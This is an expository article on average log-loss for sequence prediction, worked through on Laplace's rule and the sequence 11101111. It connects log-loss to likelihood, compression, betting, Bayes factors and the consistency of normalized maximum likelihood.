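# Average Log-Loss for Sequence Prediction and Its Equivalence to Likelihood and Lossless Compression

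## What does average log-loss measure?

Average log-loss measures how well a predictor assigns probabilities to the symbols in a sequence, such as the letters of a text or the results of coin tosses. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor assigns a probability to every symbol in a fixed list. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that arrives. The average log-loss is the mean of these losses over the sequence, and a low value means that the predictor tended to give high probability to the symbols that occurred.

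Log-loss has several names. Merhav and Feder (1998), in their information-theory survey *Universal Prediction*, call it "self-information loss" and note that the machine-learning literature prefers "log-loss". Builders of language models mostly say "cross-entropy loss". Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, call the task of assigning the probabilities "sequential probability assignment". They note that the task has a long history in data compression, gambling and investment, and that it has recently returned as next-token prediction, which is how large language models are trained (a token is a word or a piece of one).

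### The prediction game

A single probability forecast is hard to judge as right or wrong. The lecture *Online Learning under Logarithmic Loss* (Wu and Szpankowski, 2024) opens with a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain before a day that turns out sunny. The forecast may still have been good. The chance of rain changes from day to day, and each day has only one outcome to compare it with. If we assign a loss to each day's forecast and add up the losses over many days, we can at least compare two forecasters who predicted the same weather.

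The game has the same steps in every round:

1. The predictor receives the symbols so far.
2. It assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and these probabilities add up to one.
3. The next symbol arrives.
4. The predictor incurs the log-loss for that symbol.

Write Q for the predictor and $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ for the sequence. The loss in round $t$ is

$$-\log_2 Q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

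where the bar means "given". The average log-loss is the sum of these $n$ terms divided by $n$. Only the probability of the symbol that came enters the loss. How Q divided the rest among the other symbols makes no difference in that round.

Log-loss is 0 when the predictor gives probability 1 to the symbol that occurs. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4, and each further halving adds 1 bit. If the predictor gives probability 0 to a symbol that then occurs, the loss is infinite, and the average stays infinite however good the later predictions are.

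The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits to J. W. Tukey. Base e gives natural units, now usually called "nats", which are more convenient for calculus. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Changing the base multiplies every loss by the same factor, so it never changes which of two predictors did better.

The losses are defined for any sequence of symbols, random or not, including one that an opponent chose to give Q a high loss. Only some results assume that a true distribution P generates the sequence.

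### Laplace's rule on the sequence 11101111

Take the binary sequence 11101111, seven ones and a zero. It is short enough to work through by hand, and a very old predictor suits it. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised his rule of succession in the eighteenth century to answer how likely an event is to happen again after a run of successes and failures. After $t$ symbols, of which $k$ were ones, the rule gives

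$$Q(\text{next symbol is } 1) = \frac{k+1}{t+2}.$$

This is equivalent to adding an imaginary 1 and an imaginary 0 to the record and then counting frequencies. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 before any symbol arrives, and the imaginary symbols matter less as the data grows. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, treat Laplace's rule as the β = 1 case of a family of rules that add a constant β to every count.

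The table follows the rule through the eight rounds.

| Round | Symbols so far | Probability of a one | Symbol that came | Probability of that symbol | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| 4 | 111 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 2.322 |
| 5 | 1110 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 6 | 11101 | 5/7 | 1 | 5/7 | 0.485 |
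| 7 | 111011 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 1110111 | 7/9 | 1 | 7/9 | 0.363 |
| Total | | | | | 6.170 |

The total is 6.17 bits and the average 0.77 bits per symbol (4.28 and 0.53 in nats).

The zero in round 4 accounts for more than a third of the total loss. Three ones in a row had raised the predicted probability of another one to 4/5, which left 1/5 for a zero. A one would have had a loss of 0.32 bits. The zero was a quarter as probable, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so its loss was exactly 2 bits higher.

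The zero also increases the loss in later rounds, because it lowers the probability that the rule gives to each of the ones after it. If all eight symbols had been ones, the total loss would have been 3.17 bits. The single zero therefore adds 3 bits: 2 in its own round and 1 spread over the four rounds that follow.

The imaginary counts matter most at this point. A predictor that used the plain frequency $k/t$ would have reached round 4 with three ones out of three, assigned probability 1 to another one, and incurred an infinite loss. Designers of language models had the same problem with word counts, because any finite text lacks some valid phrases. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a training text that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". The simplest fix they describe is adding one to every count,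 though they say it performs too poorly for modern models based on word counts.

### Comparing predictors, and regret

A loss of 6.17 bits means little without a comparison. The simplest baseline is a fair coin, which assigns probability 1/2 to both symbols in every round. It loses exactly 1 bit per symbol on any binary sequence, so it loses 8 bits here. Laplace's rule loses 1.83 bits less because the sequence is lopsided and the rule adapts to that. On the balanced sequence 10101010, Laplace's rule loses 9.30 bits, while the fair coin still loses 8. Average log-loss depends on both the predictor and the sequence, so it can't be used to rank two predictors that ran on different data.

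At the other end stands the best constant probability. Suppose a predictor gives a one the same probability $q$ in every round. Its total loss on seven ones and a zero is

$$-7\log_2 q - \log_2(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = 7/8$, the share of ones in the sequence. The seven ones then cost 0.19 bits each and the zero costs 3, for a total of 4.35 bits. Here too the rare symbol is expensive, and in fact it accounts for over two thirds of the bill. That price is worth paying, since any $q$ that made the zero cheaper would add more than it saved on the seven ones.

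Nobody could have known to pick 7/8 before seeing the sequence, so it serves only as a benchmark. A predictor's regret is its total log-loss minus that of the best member of a comparison class, chosen in hindsight. When the class is all constant probabilities, Laplace's rule has a regret of 6.17 − 4.35 = 1.82 bits on 11101111. Some authors, including Bondaschi and Gastpar, instead measure regret against the source that generated the data, which gives a different number unless that source is also the best member in hindsight.

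Regret is only meaningful if the class is limited. As Merhav and Feder point out, every sequence has a perfect predictor, which gives each symbol probability 1 before it appears. Here it assigns probability 1 to a one in rounds 1 to 3, to a zero in round 4, and so on, so its loss is zero. If the class includes such predictors, regret equals the total loss. A small class keeps the comparison fair because its members can fit a few broad features of the data but not every symbol. For the class of constant probabilities, the regret of Laplace's rule after eight symbols is at most 3.17 bits, by a formula in the lecture slides of Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026*.

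### Perplexity

Reports on language models often give perplexity instead of average log-loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log-loss in bits, so each can be computed from the other. Lecture notes from the University of Ottawa explain that a perplexity of $k$ means the same average surprise as guessing among $k$ equally likely choices at each step.

| Predictor on 11101111 | Total loss (bits) | Average (bits per symbol) | Perplexity |
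|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 8.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Laplace's rule | 6.17 | 0.77 | 1.71 |
| Constant 7/8, chosen in hindsight | 4.35 | 0.54 | 1.46 |

The fair coin has two equally likely outcomes in every round, so its perplexity is 2. The other perplexities are not whole numbers and are best read as an effective number of equally likely outcomes.

The numbers are much larger for words. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million more. Perplexity was 962 for a model that used only the frequency of each word, 170 for one that also used the previous word, and 109 for one that used the previous two words. These are about 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. The second word of context saves 0.64 bits per word, a smaller gain than the drop from 170 to 109 suggests, and the logarithmic scale is better for judging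 how much an extra word of context helps.

Three warnings about perplexity also apply to average log-loss. If the test text is in the training data, the model's probabilities for it come out too high. Two models' scores are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, since a model that predicts pieces of words makes a different number of predictions on the same text than one that predicts whole words. Lower perplexity usually goes with better results on tasks such as translation, but it doesn't guarantee them.

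### Codes and entropy

The link between bits of log-loss and bits of storage is literal. A code gives each possible message its own string of binary digits, called a codeword, from which a decoder can recover the message. For example, the symbols A, B, C and D can have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. This code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each one ends without separators. The string 0101100 splits only into 0, 10, 110 and 0, which decodes to ABCA. If B had the codeword 01 instead, a decoder that had just read a 0 could not tell whether it was an A or the start of a B.

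An efficient code gives short codewords to common symbols. Shannon's example is telegraphy, where E, the most common letter in English, is sent as a single dot, the shortest signal. Suppose that A, B, C and D have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their log-losses are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which match the lengths of the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. In general, a symbol's ideal code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. For most probabilities this is not a whole number, but an actual code must use a whole number of bits. Many theorists ignore the difference. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a paper on combining predictors, treats "codelength" as a synonym for log-loss and drops the rounding. The omission matters little because arithmetic coding rounds once for the whole sequence instead of once per symbol.

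Entropy is the expected ideal code length under the true distribution. For a distribution P over single symbols,

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x),$$

which is the log-loss of each symbol weighted by how often that symbol comes up. The four-letter example has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Shannon showed that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. For two symbols the maximum is 1 bit, and a coin that lands on one with probability 7/8 has an entropy of 0.544 bits.

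That last figure is also the average loss of the best constant predictor on 11101111, because the entropy formula weights the two losses by 7/8 and 1/8, the proportions of ones and zeros in the sequence. The sequence itself does not have an entropy of 0.544 bits. Entropy is a property of a distribution, and eight symbols are not enough to determine which distribution produced them. A fair coin, for example, produces 11101111 with probability 1/256, the same as any other sequence of eight tosses, and its entropy is 1 bit per toss whatever the outcome.

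### Three claims about the score

Merhav and Feder give three reasons for treating log-loss as more than one convenient score among many, and each needs a proof. First, the total log-loss determines the probability Q assigns to the whole sequence, its likelihood, so the predictor with the lowest average log-loss also makes the data most probable. For Laplace's rule and 11101111, that probability should be $2^{-6.17}$, or 1/72. Second, the total log-loss is the length of a compressed file, so if the sender and receiver both use Laplace's rule, the sender should be able to transmit 11101111 in 6.17 bits plus at most about two. The third reason is the only one that assumes a true distribution P. It is that P itself has the lowest expected log-loss, so if a coin with probability 7/8 of producing a 1 generated the sequence, no predictor could expect to average less than 0.544 bits per symbol.

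## Why is total log-loss the same as the likelihood of the whole sequence?

Total log-loss and likelihood are one quantity on two scales, and the chain rule of probability connects them. The chain rule builds up the probability of a series of events one step at a time. The chance that coins A and B both land heads, for example, is the chance that A does, times the chance that B does given that A did. For a sequence of $n$ symbols the rule is

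$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n) = Q(x_1)\,Q(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots Q(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}).$$

The factors on the right are the probabilities that the predictor gave, round by round, to the symbols that came. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

$$-\log_2 Q(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 Q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The left side is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and the right side is the total log-loss. The identity holds exactly for every individual sequence, whatever produced it. Among the usual scores, only the logarithm adds up like this. Koolen describes next-step forecasts and whole-sequence probabilities as "two equivalent representations of the same object", since dividing a sequence's probability by that of the same sequence without its last symbol recovers the forecast for that symbol.

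For Laplace's rule on 11101111, the product is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac79 = \tfrac{1}{72},$$

and $\log_2 72$ is 6.17, the total from adding the eight losses.

Laplace's rule assigns probability 1/72 to every sequence of seven ones and a zero, wherever the zero falls. In 01111111 the zero comes first, when its probability is 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit instead of 2.32. The ones after it then add more loss, because the predictor has already seen a zero, and the total is again 6.17 bits. Many predictors lack this property. For one that bases each forecast on the previous symbol, for example, the order of the symbols matters a great deal.

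### The average as a typical probability

Dividing the total log-loss by $n$ and then undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the next-step probabilities, which is the $n$-th root of their product. Here the average loss is 0.771 bits, and $2^{-0.771}$ is 0.586. A predictor that gave each of the eight observed symbols probability 0.586 would also give the sequence probability 1/72. The perplexity, 1.71, is the reciprocal of 0.586.

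The ordinary mean of the eight probabilities is higher, at 0.628, and is a poor guide to the likelihood. If the probability of the zero in round 4 had been 0 instead of 1/5, the likelihood and the geometric mean would both have fallen to 0, but the ordinary mean would have fallen only to 0.603.

Small differences in average log-loss become large differences in likelihood over a long sequence. If one predictor's average loss is 0.01 bits per symbol lower than another's, the total gap over 1,000 symbols is 10 bits, and the better predictor assigns the sequence about 1,000 times more probability.

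### Maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a family of models to data, picks the model that gives the data the highest probability. The logarithm increases with probability, so this model also has the lowest total and average log-loss. Merhav and Feder call maximizing likelihood and minimizing log-loss "completely equivalent".

For example, a predictor that always gives a one the probability $q$ has likelihood $q^7(1-q)$ on 11101111. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives $7/q = 1/(1-q)$, so $q = 7/8$, the same value that minimised the log-loss. The likelihood is then 0.049, or about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 256 for a fair coin. Training a language model to lower its average log-loss on a text is also maximum-likelihood estimation, with a vast number of parameters in place of $q$.

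### Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

Suppose two predictors A and B run on the same sequence. Subtracting one total loss from the other gives

$$\text{loss of B} - \text{loss of A} = \log_2 \frac{Q_A(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Q_B(x_1,\dots,x_n)},$$

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, identify this difference with the "weight of evidence" of the statistician I. J. Good. It grows or shrinks by one term per round, so we can follow the comparison as the data arrive.

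| Round | Symbol | Laplace's rule, probability so far | Fair coin, probability so far | Ratio | Lead of Laplace's rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/30 | 1/32 | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/42 | 1/64 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/56 | 1/128 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
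| 8 | 1 | 1/72 | 1/256 | 3.56 | 1.83 |

A whole family of predictors can also act as a single predictor. Give each member a weight in advance, multiply its probability for the sequence by that weight, and add up the results. The weights form a prior distribution and the sum is the family's marginal likelihood. Laplace's rule is the predictor that results when every constant $q$ between 0 and 1 has equal weight:

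$$\int_0^1 q^7(1-q)\,dq = \frac{1}{72}.$$

When each predictor averages over its parameters in this way, the ratio of their likelihoods is a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds between two models. The fair coin has no parameters to average over, so 3.56 is the Bayes factor for a coin of unknown bias against a fair one. Someone who started with even odds would now give the unknown-bias model a probability of 78%.

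The prior can change which model has the lower total log-loss. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, simulated 100 data points scattered around a straight line with slope 0.5, then compared a constant, a straight line and a parabola. The data were continuous, so probability densities take the place of probabilities. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope, the straight line had a total log-loss of 156.26 nats and the constant 158.82, a Bayes factor of about 13 in favor of the straight line, the correct model. With a prior variance of 10,000, the straight line's loss rose to 160.81 nats, a Bayes factor of about 7 in favor of the constant.

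The chain rule explains the reversal. A very wide prior spreads the early forecasts over a wide range, so the early data points get little probability, and their large losses stay in the total. Fong and Holmes suggest starting to score only after some initial data. When they trained on 10% of the points before scoring the rest, the straight line scored best under all three priors they tried. However, the score then no longer covers the whole data set. The problem also tends to fade with more data. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) shows that when two models differ in their number of parameters, the effect of the priors is typically negligible next to the leading term for large samples.

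### Log-loss as money

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) interprets the same quantity in terms of betting. A gambler splits all of his capital across the possible outcomes of each event and reinvests whatever comes back. If he stakes the fraction $Q(x)$ on outcome $x$ and the odds return $\alpha(x)$ dollars per dollar, his wealth is multiplied by $Q(x)\,\alpha(x)$ when $x$ occurs. After many rounds, his wealth is his starting capital times the product of these factors.

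If two gamblers bet at the same odds, the odds cancel in the ratio of their final wealth, leaving the likelihood ratio. The base-2 logarithm of the wealth ratio is therefore the difference between their total log-losses. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) treats the bookmaker as a predictor too, so each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by the gambler's probability for the outcome divided by the bookmaker's.

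The ratios in the table are thus also a gambler's wealth. Someone who starts with $1, stakes according to Laplace's rule and gets even-money odds has $2.00 after three ones, drops to $0.80 when the zero comes, and finishes with $3.56. A gambler who staked 7/8 on a one in every round would have finished with $12.57, which is 3.53 times as much, and $\log_2 3.53$ is 1.82, the regret of Laplace's rule. *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016) uses the general form of this conversion to turn an upper bound on regret into a lower bound on wealth. For Laplace's rule over eight rounds, the worst-case regret is 3.17 bits, so the gambler always ends with at least a ninth of what the best constant bettor would have.

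An infinite log-loss corresponds to bankruptcy in betting. Kelly considers a gambler whose private wire reports results early but sometimes wrongly. Betting everything on each report maximises his expected capital, but he loses it all at the first error, which is certain to come if he bets forever. Kelly recommends maximising the expected logarithm of capital instead, because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets".

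This argument depends on reinvestment. Kelly points out that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the gambler may do better by holding some money back, and his wealth is no longer a simple product of stakes and odds.

The money is also a useful measure of evidence. Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2021) proposes that scientists report how much a bet against a hypothesis multiplied the money at risk, and shows that every such score is a likelihood ratio. It suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. A factor of 3.56 against the fair coin is weak on this scale. Polson and colleagues give the corresponding guarantee, Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the bettor's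 wealth ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. For 3.56 that bound is 28%, so a fair coin could easily produce such a run.

### Judging a model by its successive forecasts

*Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) set out an approach to statistics that Dawid named "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". It turns a model into a forecaster, introduces the data one point at a time, and compares each forecast with the outcome. Dawid's slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, include the rule "no peeping", which means that the forecast comes before the observation.

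By the chain rule, comparing models by their total log-loss is the same as comparing their likelihoods. Likelihood is therefore useful even if every model under comparison is false, because the likelihood ratio shows which model forecast the data better. This matters because few people believe that their model of English text or the weather is literally true.

In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk add the weak prequential principle, which says that any such assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that occurred. Total log-loss satisfies this, but a significance level generally does not. For a fair coin, the chance of seven or more ones in eight tosses is 9/256, or 3.5%, and this figure includes the probability of 11111111, which did not occur. If we had only a forecaster's eight issued probabilities and the outcomes, we could compute the log-loss but might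 have no way to find the significance level.

The prequential approach resembles cross-validation, in which a statistician fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, usually several times with different splits. Neither method uses an observation to forecast itself. In cross-validation, though, two observations can each help to forecast the other, while a prequential forecast uses only earlier observations. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes proved that for a Bayesian predictor, if the order of the data carries no information, the log marginal likelihood equals the average cross-validation log score, summed over every possible size of test set. The paper also notes a drawback of including every size: 10% of the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data.

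### Forecasting in turn and forecasting at once

The chain rule requires each forecast to use the earlier outcomes. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives an example with two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. Before any flip, the right forecast for each coin is 50% heads, so a single forecast cannot distinguish them.

Suppose the second coin lands heads twice. This sequence has probability 1/2, which corresponds to a log-loss of 1 bit. A predictor that forecasts the flips one at a time, seeing each result before the next forecast, loses 1 bit on the first flip and nothing on the second, because by then it gives heads probability 1. If it must forecast both flips before seeing either, it gives heads probability 1/2 each time and loses 2 bits. That is the negative base-2 logarithm of 1/4, the probability that two independent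 fair coins both land heads. Forecasting both flips in advance therefore amounts to using a different predictor, one that treats the flips as independent.

The opposite mistake is to let each forecast use too much.

| Forecasts for two heads | Loss on flip 1 (bits) | Loss on flip 2 (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| In turn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each flip given the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

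In the last row, each flip has probability 1 given the other, so the total loss is zero even though the pair had only a 50% chance. Two tails would also give zero loss, so the method assigns probability 1 to each of two mutually exclusive results, which no predictor can do. Such scores can still be useful for tuning a model's hyperparameters, the settings that a user fixes before fitting. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) proposes one that forecasts each data point from all the others. The paper reports better results in practice than with the ordinary prequential score, and the new score does not depend on the order of the data, but its total is no longer a log-likelihood.

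The gap between simultaneous and sequential forecasts can grow with every symbol. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two forecasters who both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single flip. One treats the flips as independent, and the other believes the coin lands either only heads or only tails. If ten flips all come up tails, the first forecaster gave that sequence a probability of $1/3^{10}$, a loss of 15.8 bits, and the second gave it 1/3, a loss of 1.58 bits.

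Something similar happens with neural networks. Osband and colleagues trained several kinds of network on randomly generated classification problems and measured how much higher their log-loss was than that of a forecaster that knew the true probabilities. On single predictions, a plain network and an ensemble of networks with added random "prior functions" both scored 0.129. On joint predictions of ten labels, the plain network scored 1.367 and the ensemble 1.015. This matters for decisions, because the value of trying an option often depends on what its result would reveal about later ones. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that minimising log-loss on single predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guesses, whereas minimising the joint log-loss leads to good decisions.

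### Why a hindsight fit is not a prediction score

The best constant probability, which has a total loss of 4.35 bits on 11101111, is a benchmark chosen after seeing the whole sequence. In *Following the Flattened Leader*, Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij distinguish this hindsight fit from sequential prediction. A sequential predictor can re-estimate the best constant after each symbol and use it to predict the next one. The hindsight fit uses the estimate from the whole sequence to predict every symbol, so even its first forecast depends on the zero in round 4.

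A predictor's next-step probabilities add up to one in each round, so its probabilities for all 256 binary sequences of length eight must also add up to one. This gives a simple test for whether a set of scores could have come from a predictor. For example, if each sequence gets the probability that its own best constant prediction assigns to it, the all-ones and all-zeros sequences each get 1, and 11101111 gets 0.049. The sum over all 256 sequences is about 4.25, so no predictor could achieve all of these scores.

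Shafer makes the same objection to reading too much into a small significance level. The 3.5% for seven or more ones corresponds to a bet that pays 28 to 1, but only someone who already knew the result would have known to place that bet. Shafer calls it cheating to pretend otherwise.

Always giving 1 a probability of 7/8 is valid if someone fixes that number before the first symbol, and the loss on 11101111 is then 4.35 bits. But the loss on 00010000 is 21.19 bits, while the loss under Laplace's rule is 6.17 bits on both sequences.

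## When does a probability for whole sequences give valid next-step predictions?

Laplace's rule gives the sequence 1110 probability 1/20. Its two one-symbol extensions, 11101 and 11100, have probabilities 1/30 and 1/60, which add up to 1/20. A formula that assigns a probability to every sequence can serve as a predictor only if each sequence's probability equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. Checking that the probabilities of all 256 binary sequences of length eight add up to one isn't enough, because that check doesn't compare one length with another. Some respected statistical methods assign probabilities that add up to one at every length and still don't define a predictor.

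### The consistency condition

Let $x$ stand for any sequence and $xa$ for the same sequence followed by the symbol $a$. Probabilities for sequences of every length are consistent when the empty sequence has probability 1 and, for every $x$,

$$\sum_a Q(xa) = Q(x).$$

*Offline to Online Conversion* (Hutter, 2014) calls this property "time-consistency" and uses it interchangeably with the equivalent requirement that next-step probabilities add up to one.

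Suppose first that Q is consistent. Then the ratios $Q(a \mid x) = Q(xa)/Q(x)$ form a valid forecast for the symbol $a$ after $x$, because they are never negative and their sum over $a$ is $Q(x)/Q(x) = 1$. By the chain rule, their product over all rounds is the probability of the whole sequence. If $Q(x) = 0$, the ratio is undefined, but every extension of $x$ also has probability 0, so any forecast will do.

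Now suppose we start from a predictor, whose forecasts add up to one after every $x$. It gives $xa$ the probability $Q(x)\,Q(a \mid x)$, so the sum over $a$ is $Q(x)$. The empty sequence has probability 1 because its probability is a product with no factors.

A mixture of consistent predictors with fixed weights is also consistent, because the consistency condition is linear in the probabilities. Laplace's rule is such a mixture over all constant probabilities. If the weights change with the length of the sequence, the mixture may not be consistent.

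### One law for infinite sequences

By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a consistent $Q$ determines exactly one probability law on infinite sequences that gives probability $Q(x)$ to the sequences beginning with $x$. The theorem needs consistency because the same set of sequences can be described in more than one way. For example, the infinite coin sequences that begin with H are exactly those that begin with HH or HT, so $Q(H)$ must equal $Q(HH) + Q(HT)$.

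*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) builds the law for language models with a related result, Carathéodory's theorem. It starts with the probabilities of sets of sequences that share a beginning and extends them to a much larger collection of sets. It can't start with individual infinite sequences because, for a fair coin, each has probability 0, although together they have probability 1. Both can be true because the rule that probabilities add up applies only to collections that can be put in a numbered list, and the infinite sequences of heads and tails can't be.

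Harremoës (2013) argues in *Extendable MDL* that we should always treat a finite sequence as the beginning of a possible longer finite sequence, but that we don't need to imagine an infinite one.

### Predictions up to a fixed length

A distribution over sequences of one fixed length always yields forecasts up to that length. For binary sequences of length eight, for example, the probability of a shorter sequence is the total probability of the length-eight sequences that begin with it. These totals are consistent because every length-eight sequence that begins with a shorter $x$ also begins with exactly one of the extensions $xa$. The ratios of successive totals are the forecasts for rounds 1 to 8. From round 9 on, any predictor works, such as a fair coin.

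The sums can be too long to compute directly. For binary sequences of length 100, finding the probability of a single first symbol requires adding $2^{99}$ terms, unless the distribution has structure that simplifies the calculation.

A harder problem arises when a method defines a separate distribution for each sequence length. Each distribution gives valid predictions up to its own length, but two of them can give different predictions for the same round. The horizon, meaning the total sequence length, must therefore be chosen before prediction starts.

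### Normalized maximum likelihood

Normalized maximum likelihood, or NML, is the best-known example. It starts from a class of predictors, such as all constant probabilities for a coin, and finds the highest probability that any of them assigns to each sequence. These maximum probabilities add up to more than one (4.25 for coin sequences of length eight), so NML divides each by their sum. Yuri Shtarkov introduced the method in 1987. It has the smallest possible worst-case regret for sequences of the length used in the sum.

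For two coin flips, the best-fit probability of 00 is 1, because a coin that always lands on 0 fits perfectly. Likewise, 11 has best-fit probability 1. For 01 and 10, the best fit is a fair coin, which gives each sequence probability 1/4. NML divides each of these four values by their sum, 5/2, so 00 gets probability 2/5 and 01 gets 1/10.

For three flips, 000 and 111 have best-fit probability 1, and each of the other six sequences has $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{4}{27}$. These eight values sum to 26/9, so NML gives 000 probability 9/26 and 001 probability 2/39. Those two probabilities sum to 31/78, which is slightly less than 2/5.

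| First two flips | NML for length 2 | Total of the two extensions, NML for length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 31/78 = 0.397 |
| 01 | 1/10 = 0.100 | 4/39 = 0.103 |
| 10 | 1/10 = 0.100 | 4/39 = 0.103 |
| 11 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 31/78 = 0.397 |

Both columns add up to one, but they disagree because, before normalization, adding a third flip and summing over its two values multiplies the best-fit probability of 00 by 31/27 and that of 01 by 32/27. If the two factors were equal, normalization would cancel them and the two lengths would give the same probabilities.

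NML's forecasts therefore depend on the planned length of the sequence, even when the data so far are the same. After a first 0, the NML probability of a second 0 is 0.800 for a planned total of two flips, 0.795 for three, 0.791 for four and 0.783 for eight. It falls toward 0.75 as the planned length grows.

The NML distribution for a fixed sequence length gives next-step predictions up to that length, though they take a lot of computation. Roos and Rissanen conclude in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models* that NML "does not define a random process" and so can't be used for prediction, but this is true only of the NML distributions for all lengths taken together.

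Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014) showed in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* how to do that computation quickly. They proved that NML is often a weighted sum of members of the class, with one term for each value that a summary of the data can take. For $n$ coin flips the summary is the number of ones, so $n+1$ coins are enough. For length 2, coins that land on 1 with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 reproduce the NML probabilities exactly when given weights 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10. For length 3, coins with probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 need weights 7/26, 6/26, 6/26 and 7/26.

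The forecasts are easy to compute in this form because each coin's probability for a short sequence is simple. The inconsistency arises because the mixture's weights change with the horizon, whereas a mixture with fixed weights is consistent.

The weights can also be negative. Barron and colleagues give an example with one observation that can take three values and a class of three distributions, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac27, \tfrac37, \tfrac27)$. NML gives each value probability 1/3, and the only weights that produce this are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. With evenly spaced coins, negative weights appear from length 10 onward. Negative weights are harmless because they are only used for calculation, and every probability that NML gives to an outcome is still non-negative.

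### Hutter's four repairs

Hutter studies the general case, in which a method supplies a probability distribution $q_n$ for each length $n$. The goal is to turn these distributions into one predictor that loses little more than $q_n$ at every length $n$. Hutter measures such a predictor by its extra loss, the largest amount by which its total log-loss on a sequence of length $n$ can exceed that of $q_n$.

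The simplest repair is to use the ratio $q_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)/q_{t-1}(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ as the forecast anyway. This leaves every whole-sequence probability unchanged, but if the family is inconsistent, the ratios for the possible next symbols don't add up to 1 after some sequences. For NML on coin flips, they add up to 155/156 after 00 and to 40/39 after 01. The average of these sums, weighted by the probabilities $q_{t-1}$ of the sequences, is always 1, so if the sum is below 1 after one sequence, it must be above 1 after another.

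The next step is to divide the ratios by their sum. This normalization always gives a valid forecast, and for a small alphabet it is cheap. It can also do great damage. In Hutter's example, $q_n$ treats the symbols as independent flips of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 2/3 if $n$ is even and 1/3 if $n$ is odd. Each $q_n$ is a perfectly good distribution. But after three ones, the ratio for a fourth is

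$$\frac{(2/3)^4}{(1/3)^3} = \frac{16}{3},$$

which is far too large for a probability. After normalization, the predictor gives a 1 probability 1/3 in odd rounds and 2/3 in even rounds, whatever came before.

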